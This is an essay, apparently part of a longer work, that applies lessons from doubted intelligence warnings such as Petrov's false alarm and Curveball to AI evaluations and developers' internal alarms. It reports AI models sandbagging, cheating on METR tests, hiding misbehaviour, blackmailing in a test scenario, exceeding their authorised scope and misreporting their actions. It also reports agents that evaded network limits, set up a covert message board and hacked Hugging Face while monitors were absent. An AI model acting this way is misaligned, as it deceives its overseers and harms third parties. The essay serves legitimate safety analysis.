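On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), a Soviet jet had recently shot down a Korean airliner, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the monitoring station. His job was to confirm an attack to the Soviet leaders, who could then strike back while the missiles were still in the air.

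According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles rather than five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Wikipedia's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that the system was new and that the alarm had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

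Petrov's accounts of what he did next differ. He told TIME in 2015 that he had reported the alarm to his commanders as false. According to a document in the National Security Archive that draws on his interview with The Washington Post, he decided not to notify them at all. In both versions he did not confirm an attack, and no missiles came. After a six-month investigation, he and his colleagues found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch.

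Petrov's point about the number of missiles shows how a detail can weaken a warning. A fault could easily produce five false launches, but a real first strike would almost certainly be much larger. A report of five missiles was therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a report of hundreds from the same satellites would have been.

Petrov told TIME that he thought the alarm had a 50-50 chance of being real, but that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. His choice fits the rule, because retaliation would not have stopped missiles already on their way, and retaliation by mistake would have started a nuclear war. His hesitation would not have weakened deterrence either, because deterrence depends on what the enemy expects, and the Americans would not have known that he hesitated. It is less clear how close the world came to war, since his superiors might also have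 doubted the alarm.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Fit with existing belief | Suspected motive | Burden of the response | Cheap partial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Poor: Stalin thought Hitler was bluffing | Britain wanted a Soviet-German war | Mobilising might provoke Germany | An early alert, which Stalin left until the last evening |
| Israel, 1973 | Poor: Egypt would not start a war it could not win | Some later alleged deception by Marwan | A large call-up of reservists; an air strike might cost American support | High alert for the regular army, which Elazar ordered |
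| Curveball, 2003 | Good: analysts assumed Iraq was hiding weapons | Asylum | War | Questioning him and checking his travel records, which the CIA did only after the invasion |
| Petrov, 1983 | Mixed: an attack seemed possible, but not one with five missiles | None | Possible nuclear war | Waiting for ground radar, which Petrov did |

How recipients first reacted to a warning is best predicted by whether it fit their existing beliefs. They rejected or played down the warnings that conflicted with their assumptions in 1941 and 1973, and accepted the one that confirmed them in 2003. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a surprising claim, and Petrov did so with good results. But people go wrong when they interpret contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. Stalin treated warnings of an attack as evidence of British deception. The CIA told a senior policymaker that years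 of fruitless searches indicated that the Iraqi laboratories were well hidden. If a search had a 50% chance of finding any laboratories that existed, its failure should have halved the odds that there were any.

Leaders and analysts also misjudged whose motives to suspect. Stalin had good reason to suspect Britain, but he also suspected people who had no interest in helping it. The American analysts paid too little attention to Curveball's desire for asylum, although the operations officer had noticed that Curveball became less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany.

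If people always demanded more trust before taking a more drastic step, the American government would have required better evidence than Israel did. It had other reasons for going to war, but it also failed to bring together what different officials knew. The division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. Powell knew how much depended on the information, but not how weak it was. Anyone applying the rule needs to know both how likely the danger is and what people intend to do about it, and apparently almost nobody who could have stopped Powell's speech knew both.

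A partial step with few drawbacks was available in every case. Petrov's was the easiest, since he only had to wait a few minutes to learn more. Pressing the Germans for access to Curveball would have strained relations, but the Commission concluded that CIA leaders should have pressed harder. Elazar's alert was a sensible response to a threat his intelligence service considered unlikely, but a partial step can make people feel safer than they are.

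### Signals, noise and inevitable failure

The best-known explanation of why governments miss true warnings comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, clues to what the enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or conflicting information around them. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her argument, the United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier alarms had made it less vigilant. American planners also assumed that Japan would not start a war it could not hope to win, and Israel would later assume the same about Egypt.

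Noise makes a signal hard to use because a clue may fit several possibilities equally well. The Americans could not tell from a report that Japan was preparing for war whether to defend Hawaii or the Philippines, because such a report was about as likely whichever one Japan planned to attack. Stalin had a similar problem working out when Germany would attack. A commander who receives clues like these can warn people now or wait for clearer ones. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, models this choice mathematically.

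Wohlstetter's account of analysts struggling to find a signal among many unrelated reports does not fit the Curveball case well. Curveball's claims dominated the evidence on mobile laboratories, so the analysts needed to check one man's story, and better methods of sorting information would not have done that for them.

Betts argues that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people's judgements are ambivalent, and reforms introduced after one failure decay before the next. Many remedies also create new problems. His notes give an example from two crises. In 1973, American decision-makers disregarded signs of war because finished analysis had played down the danger. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, they went wrong partly by relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. A rule favouring either kind of evidence would have helped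 in one crisis and hurt in the other.

Worst-case analysis, a remedy Betts rejects, has the same weakness. If Israel had assumed the worst, it would have mobilised in time. But the same approach would have given Curveball even more weight and might have led Petrov to confirm the attack. Betts also notes that leaders without expertise struggle to choose between experts who disagree. Meir faced this problem when Elazar and Dayan gave her conflicting advice.

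Betts blames major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. This fits Stalin well but the other failures less well. Meir and Dayan followed their own intelligence service's assessment until the night before the war. Powell spent several days trying to remove dubious claims from his speech, and his CIA advisers failed to tell him that this one was dubious.

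Organisations can prevent some failures even if others are inevitable. American military intelligence had no procedure for attaching a fabrication notice to reports it had discredited, so analysts had to remember which ones they could no longer use. It has since begun reissuing such reports with the notice attached. This change would have kept the claims of the exile group's informant out of Powell's speech, but it would not have corrected the analysts' assumptions about Iraq, which the Commission considered the main cause of the error.

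### Hindsight and famous failures

Readers know how these cases ended, so the right answer looks more obvious than it was. In May 1941, Sorge's dates were among many predictions, though they seem remarkable now. Greenspan reports that Soviet intelligence purportedly named the exact or nearly exact date at least 47 times in the ten days before the invasion. That figure means little without knowing how often Soviet intelligence named a wrong date.

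Hindsight also makes Petrov's judgment look better than it was. By his own estimate, the missiles were as likely to be real as not, and he would have had the same evidence if they had been real. It is fairer to judge a decision by how well people used the information they had or could easily have obtained. The Commission took roughly this approach to Curveball. It accepted that informants sometimes deceive even careful agencies, but criticised American intelligence for failing to check him.

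The choice of cases is another source of distortion. Grabo points out that successful warnings attract little attention, partly because it is hard to prove that a warning prevented a disaster and partly because governments keep the details secret. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who observed that if an attacker cancels an attack after losing the element of surprise, the prediction of war appears to have been wrong.

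Elazar may have lost his credibility over a mobilisation that worked. Many Israelis believe that Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring of 1973 and that Israel's partial mobilisation deterred them, but Gelber, in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, argues from the documents that no attack was imminent. The same might have happened to Marwan's final warning. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that Zamir's message mentioned a chance of averting the war by making the Egyptian plan public. If Israel had done so and Sadat had called off the attack, critics could have dismissed the 99% warning as another of Marwan's false alarms.

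A good record of predictions can be just as misleading. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. That would make him right about 96% of the time, but a country that relied on him would have been unprepared for both world wars.

These four famous cases therefore cannot show how often doubted warnings are true, or whether acting on them is usually worthwhile. Two of the warnings were true and two were false, but that split only reflects which cases are included here. Most of the warnings in the previous section's example were false alarms, and hardly any historian would write about those.

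The cases can, however, disprove rules that are supposed to work every time. Curveball's reports were false despite being full of technical detail, so detail does not guarantee truth. Marwan's last warning was correct even though earlier ones had come to nothing, so a source's past false alarms are not a sufficient reason to ignore the next warning. Petrov's computers were wrong even though they reported the launch with the highest degree of certainty. Finding out which rules work best on average would require a record of ordinary warnings, including false alarms and warnings nobody followed up. Intelligence historians seldom have such a record, but an AI developer could compile one by logging every alarm from its monitors and what each turned out to be.

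## Evaluation results that may not be valid

The tests that AI developers run on their models can give wrong results without anyone intending it, as the satellites did in Petrov's false alarm. Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do, while others measure propensity, or what it tends to do without being told to. Either kind can overstate or understate a danger, so a developer that doubts a result needs to know which error is more likely.

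### How a test can mislead

Testers may not try hard enough to draw out a model's ability. This work, called elicitation, can involve retraining the model so that it stops refusing, rewording its instructions, or giving it more tools and time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report on a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, treats test scores as a lower bound because better elicitation might raise them. It also reports that the software apparently changed while the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The model stopped carrying out long chains of searches, began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and scored lower than an older model, o3. Those scores were a poor measure of what the model could do when the software worked normally.

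A model can also score well without having the ability being tested. If the answers are online, a model that can browse may look them up, which testers call contamination. Or a model may cheat by exploiting a fault in the test.

A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a model read in its instructions that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it had without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

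Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the results of a propensity test too reassuring. Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations, and the models identified which came from evaluations much better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying someone else's transcript is different from knowing that one is being tested oneself, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. More direct evidence came later, in June 2026, when METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment while METR was testing it. In practice, developers need to know whether a model behaves differently when it finds signs of a test, whatever it knows about itself.

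Finally, a scenario can be so artificial that a model's behaviour in it predicts little about its behaviour elsewhere. This is the main complaint of people who distrust alarming results.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon failed mainly because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

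The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a person barefoot and over 3,000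 for the same person in boots.

METR still assessed the danger of GPT-5.6 Sol, using other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but some of that evidence came from the developer, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

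The cheating ruined the measurement of the model's capabilities but gave METR direct evidence of how the model tended to behave.

### Why hidden ability weakens reassuring results more

The possibility that a model is hiding an ability casts much more doubt on a reassuring result than on an alarming one, because a model can deliberately fail a task it is able to do but cannot choose to succeed at one that is beyond it.

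Suppose that 200 of 1,000 imaginary models have a dangerous ability. A test gives an alarming result for 90% of the models that have the ability and, by mistake, for 10% of those that lack it. Then suppose that half of the capable models hide their ability and always pass:

| | Alarming results | Reassuring results |
|---|---|---|
| 200 capable models, none hiding | 180 | 20 |
| 200 capable models, half hiding | 90 | 110 |
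| 800 models without the ability | 80 | 720 |

If no model hides its ability, an alarming result raises the probability of danger from 20% to 69%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 2.7%. If half of the capable models hide their ability, an alarming result raises the probability to 53%, and a reassuring one lowers it only to 13%. The alarming result still more than doubles the probability, but the reassuring result loses most of its value, since a model that passes is about five times as likely to be dangerous as it would be if no model hid its ability.

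This can change what a developer should do. Under the earlier thresholds of 3% for an investigation and 10% for a pause, a pass at 2.7% would justify neither, but a pass at 13% would justify a pause.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If leaked answers raised the share of the harmless models that triggered false alarms from 10% to 40%, and no model hid its ability, a model with an alarming result would have only a 36% chance of being dangerous. The chance for a model with a reassuring result would still be just 4%. A developer that knows only that a test is "flawed" therefore cannot tell which results to discount.

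An alarming result can also lose its value as evidence if almost every capable model hides its abilities, because most alarms then come from harmless models. This does not apply to a result that a harmless model could not produce. For example, a model that breaks into a well-protected system through a previously unknown flaw has shown that it can do so, regardless of how many other models hide their abilities.

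The same reasoning applies to propensity tests, where good behaviour is the reassuring result. METR found it encouraging that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says testing before release cannot show whether a model has improved or only learned to hide its misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

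Anyone using this argument could repeat the CIA's mistake of treating failed searches as a sign that Iraq's laboratories were well hidden. Good behaviour in a test is evidence that a model is dangerous only if dangerous models behave well in that test more often than safe ones do. Otherwise it is at least slightly reassuring. Unlike the CIA, METR has some independent evidence of concealment, but it would need such evidence about each later model too.

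GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, soon raised this problem. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning that it acts most closely as its developers intend. But the UK government's AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

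Both findings could be right, since the tests put the model in different situations. But OpenAI's result is easier to discount. OpenAI strengthened Astra's training and then modelled its test on a particular incident, so Astra may have learned to behave well in situations like that one without becoming more restrained in general. AISI's result at least shows that the restraint did not extend to every simulation.

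### The case against alarming results

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that researchers have been too quick to believe alarming results about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. They compare this research to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

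Some studies of AI models may have prompted the behaviour they reported. In one experiment by Anthropic, a model playing a company's assistant discovered that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the model's goal and put it under strong pressure. They also criticise studies that gave a model conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Such a model is behaving much like one that wavers between recommending two desserts after receiving conflicting instructions, which nobody would consider sinister.

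The critics' other main complaint is that many studies lack a control condition, a comparison that would test for a more ordinary explanation. In an early study of sandbagging, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models complied, which could simply mean that they follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The critics accept that this was cheating, but the researchers' definition also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

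These faults matter because they can lower the likelihood ratio. If a scenario is so leading that 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones misbehave in it, misbehaviour raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 22%.

One objection Summerfield and colleagues anticipate is that a single case is enough to show that something dangerous can happen. They answer that nobody can tell a lasting tendency from an accident without repeating the test, just as one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. They concede more to the objection that models change too quickly for researchers to run every possible control, and accept that releasing rough findings early is sometimes justified.

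Another reply is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because considering the stakes when judging the evidence invites bias. They are right about how to judge the evidence, but higher stakes do justify acting on weaker evidence. A developer can therefore agree that the blackmail experiment is weak evidence and still decide to monitor its models for similar behaviour.

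Prompting by researchers is a weaker reason to dismiss a result. Summerfield and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves only when instructed much less worrying than one that does so unasked, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. But Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that users prompt models to do all sorts of things, and that nobody should want to release a model that is one bad prompt away from dangerous behaviour.

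More recent evidence has weakened the objection that scheming appears only in fictional scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks, which involved no fictional affair or threat of shutdown, and the models that broke into Hugging Face attacked real servers. But METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the critics' demand for control conditions still applies.

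### What developers did when tests were inconclusive

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for these protections and applied them as a precaution.

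OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. The model did no better than earlier ones on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, though the earlier models had already beaten the human average of 40%. It corrected faulty laboratory procedures better than any earlier model, but not as well as a typical expert. It correctly answered four of ten questions that required searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

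OpenAI argued that several improvements that each looked minor could together put a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to rely on comparing each model with the one before it. If every model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single comparison will show when the danger began.

OpenAI acted before it had finished testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public example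 of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have copied those attacks from a published solution. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

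In all three cases, the developer restricted the model but eventually released it:

| Model | What the developer restricted | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | General release, with an option to relax the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary |
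| ChatGPT agent | Detailed help with dangerous biology, through refusals, automated checks on all traffic and bans on offending users | General release, including web browsing and the ability to run code |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work that did not meet the new security rules; after release, advanced hacking features | Training and tests that met the rules; release on 3 September |

Astra's release date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features at first.

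OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so it is difficult to say how much of it resulted from the inconclusive tests. The slowdown included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a longer delay to the company's largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Without a real incident, a doubtful test result might not have been enough to stop that training.

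### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It announced the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep working on the underlying model.

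OpenAI does not seem to have distrusted these results. Jain said the model had fallen short of a standard, whereas in its earlier statements about ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra, the company said there was something it could not determine. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The earlier model serves as a rough control, since a contrived scenario should have affected both. Evaluation awareness is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that recognised a test would probably behave better. However, OpenAI has not named the two evaluations, so outsiders cannot check whether they were sound.

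OpenAI's decision to cancel a launch is weak evidence that developers act on warnings they distrust, because the company apparently believed the results that led to the cancellation.

The type of danger may also explain why OpenAI withheld this model but released the others with restrictions. A developer can block requests about pathogens and still sell a model for other uses, but a tendency to exceed instructions could appear in any task, so there is no single subject to block. Correcting it can also make the model less useful. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI may also have had less to lose by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

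### Whether precautionary classification solves the problem

Precautionary classification means treating a model as past a danger threshold because tests cannot rule out that it is. This fits the rule for action thresholds well. Suppose the possible damage is 10 units, as before, and a filter costs 0.2 units and averts half of the damage. The filter is then worth installing if the chance of danger is above 4%, so a developer that puts the chance at 13% after a doubtful pass does not need a better test first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, praised OpenAI for taking this approach with ChatGPT agent, and NTI's *Risky Business* recommends it as a model for other developers. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, even though the company was unsure of the danger.

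A developer that adds safeguards instead of determining whether a model is dangerous must rely on tests of those safeguards. ChatGPT agent had a two-stage filter, and on deliberately difficult examples the second stage caught about 84% of the dangerous content. About 35% of what it flagged was harmless. In a test of attempts to trick models into forbidden hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of these results covers only one layer of protection, and both models had others. Still, a developer that doubts its tests of dangerous ability should also ask whether its safeguard tests include the methods a determined attacker would use.

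A developer that takes a precaution at one threshold still relies on tests to show that its model hasn't reached the next. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for even stricter ones. That conclusion would have been weaker if the model had abilities the tests missed. A developer can use precautions to delay relying on a reassuring test result, but it will have to rely on one eventually if it intends to release the model.

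It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on people who wanted to go ahead, by requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before applying weaker protections. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe internal alerts also puts the burden on them. But Anthropic also decides what counts as proof, and can reach a different conclusion from a rival. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

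Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of OpenAI's launch, criticises the company for not saying whether it had put the security controls for a High model in place, and adds that nobody outside could disprove a claim that it had. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol but needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

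The wording of a precaution can also leave a company's obligations unclear. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached Level 3 differed from one that Anthropic was merely treating as if it had, and wondered whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The safeguards would be the same either way, but any promise that applied only once a model had reached the level might not take effect. A developer could prevent this by writing its commitments to apply as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached the level.

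Writing when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Leicht argued that developers kept publishing alarming results and then releasing the models, which taught everyone that such results required no response. In his view, releasing the models was a scandal if the results showed a present danger. If they showed only where the technology was heading, the dramatic presentation was misleading, and sceptics would later accuse testers of raising false alarms. He proposed that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation about release and specify whether it concerned the current model or future ones.

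Developers have since added safeguards, delayed training and cancelled a launch in response to alarming test results, which counts partly against his view. But a precautionary label can become routine. OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High in biology in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. If every new model receives the label, people will stop treating it as news, although the protections that come with it may still work.

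If nobody uses these models to make a biological weapon, that will not settle whether those protections were needed, because the safeguards may have worked or the models may never have been dangerous. Further tests of the models without their safeguards would help to resolve the question. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 for this purpose and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

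## Alarms and incidents inside AI developers

Unlike scheduled evaluations, alarms and incidents come without notice, often to on-call staff who have to decide within hours what they mean. The most detailed public record of how a developer handled such signals is OpenAI's account of the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios summarized the account by writing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The account includes both kinds of failure, which have different remedies.

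### The signals before the breach

The models were working as agents, which means that they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had cut many of them off from the internet and did not intend agents with separate tasks to communicate. They got round both restrictions through Artifactory, the JFrog product from which OpenAI let them download software, and they turned part of it into a message board. OpenAI gives this sequence:

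| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not published; the agents' work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
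| 5 July | After an outage, an alert led responders to evidence of an unauthorised takeover of Artifactory | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping the tests that day |

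The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, after the tests had resumed and while nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

Disbelief probably does not explain what happened in late May, because the team saw the activity firsthand. OpenAI has not published what the team thought of it or whom, if anyone, it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that staff decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. That is an inference, and he complains that OpenAI included none of its employees' reasoning in its postmortem. The team may have thought the activity harmless, had no obvious person to tell, or told someone who did nothing.

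Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were accessing the internet. But a company can act on such knowledge only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the work.

OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI confirms that the model behind the attack trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. During one of its training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If someone had stopped the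 earlier models' activity in late May, the model might never have learned this behaviour.

### The alarm of 27 June and the outage

OpenAI does not explain why the responders who confirmed the activity on 27 June thought the test could continue. A plausible reason is that the alarm reported a port sweep (a scan of a network for open connections), which agents taking a hacking test can be expected to do.

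Suppose, with invented figures, that agents scan the network in 90% of dangerous runs and 60% of harmless ones. A scan would then raise the probability of danger from 2%, the starting point in the earlier examples, to only about 3%. A message board linking separate tests is much harder to explain innocently. If one appeared in 30% of dangerous runs and 3% of harmless ones, whether or not there was also a scan, it would raise the probability further, to about 23%, which is above the earlier 10% threshold for a pause. On these figures, the responders were right to be relaxed about the scan that set off the alarm, but not about the message board they found when they investigated.

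They also did not know that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before. OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

Staff took the alert that followed the outage seriously. They took Artifactory offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and removed the flaw that had let the agents take control. But early on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were online again by another route, and that afternoon they had a new message board. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still tended to look for others.

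The leaders in charge of the response might have expected this if they had known what their colleagues knew. OpenAI says neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to them at the time. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether nobody told the leaders or they received a report that did not convey why it mattered. In either case, the leaders' failure to expect this had little to do with whether they trusted the source.

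Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, as OpenAI acknowledges, which removed the evidence from the working system. But OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage, so an investigator who knew about the board could still have read it there.

### Silence during the breach

The people running the hacking tests received no alarm while their agents attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate and notes that the company learned of its role only about a week later. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It was using them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests, so the lack of an alarm from them was no evidence of safety.

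Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes software that uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and says the correlation between signals exposed the attack. OpenAI also had several signals, but different people held them.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI took the announcement seriously enough to contact Hugging Face the next day, but as a possible victim. It also had some reason to check its own logs, because it had confirmed in June that agents in its hacking tests were moving through its internal network. But its leaders thought they had dealt with that problem in early July, and many outsiders could have used an AI agent to attack Hugging Face.

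The alert of 19 July came at 12.03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents took full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with its alarms, but their access shows how a monitor can become less reliable during the emergency it is meant to detect.

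OpenAI still did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because of the attack. The two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

### False alarms

People may respond weakly to an alarm because earlier ones were false. The best-known evidence comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, comparing areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After allowing for other influences on casualties, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation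 in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the study did not account for.

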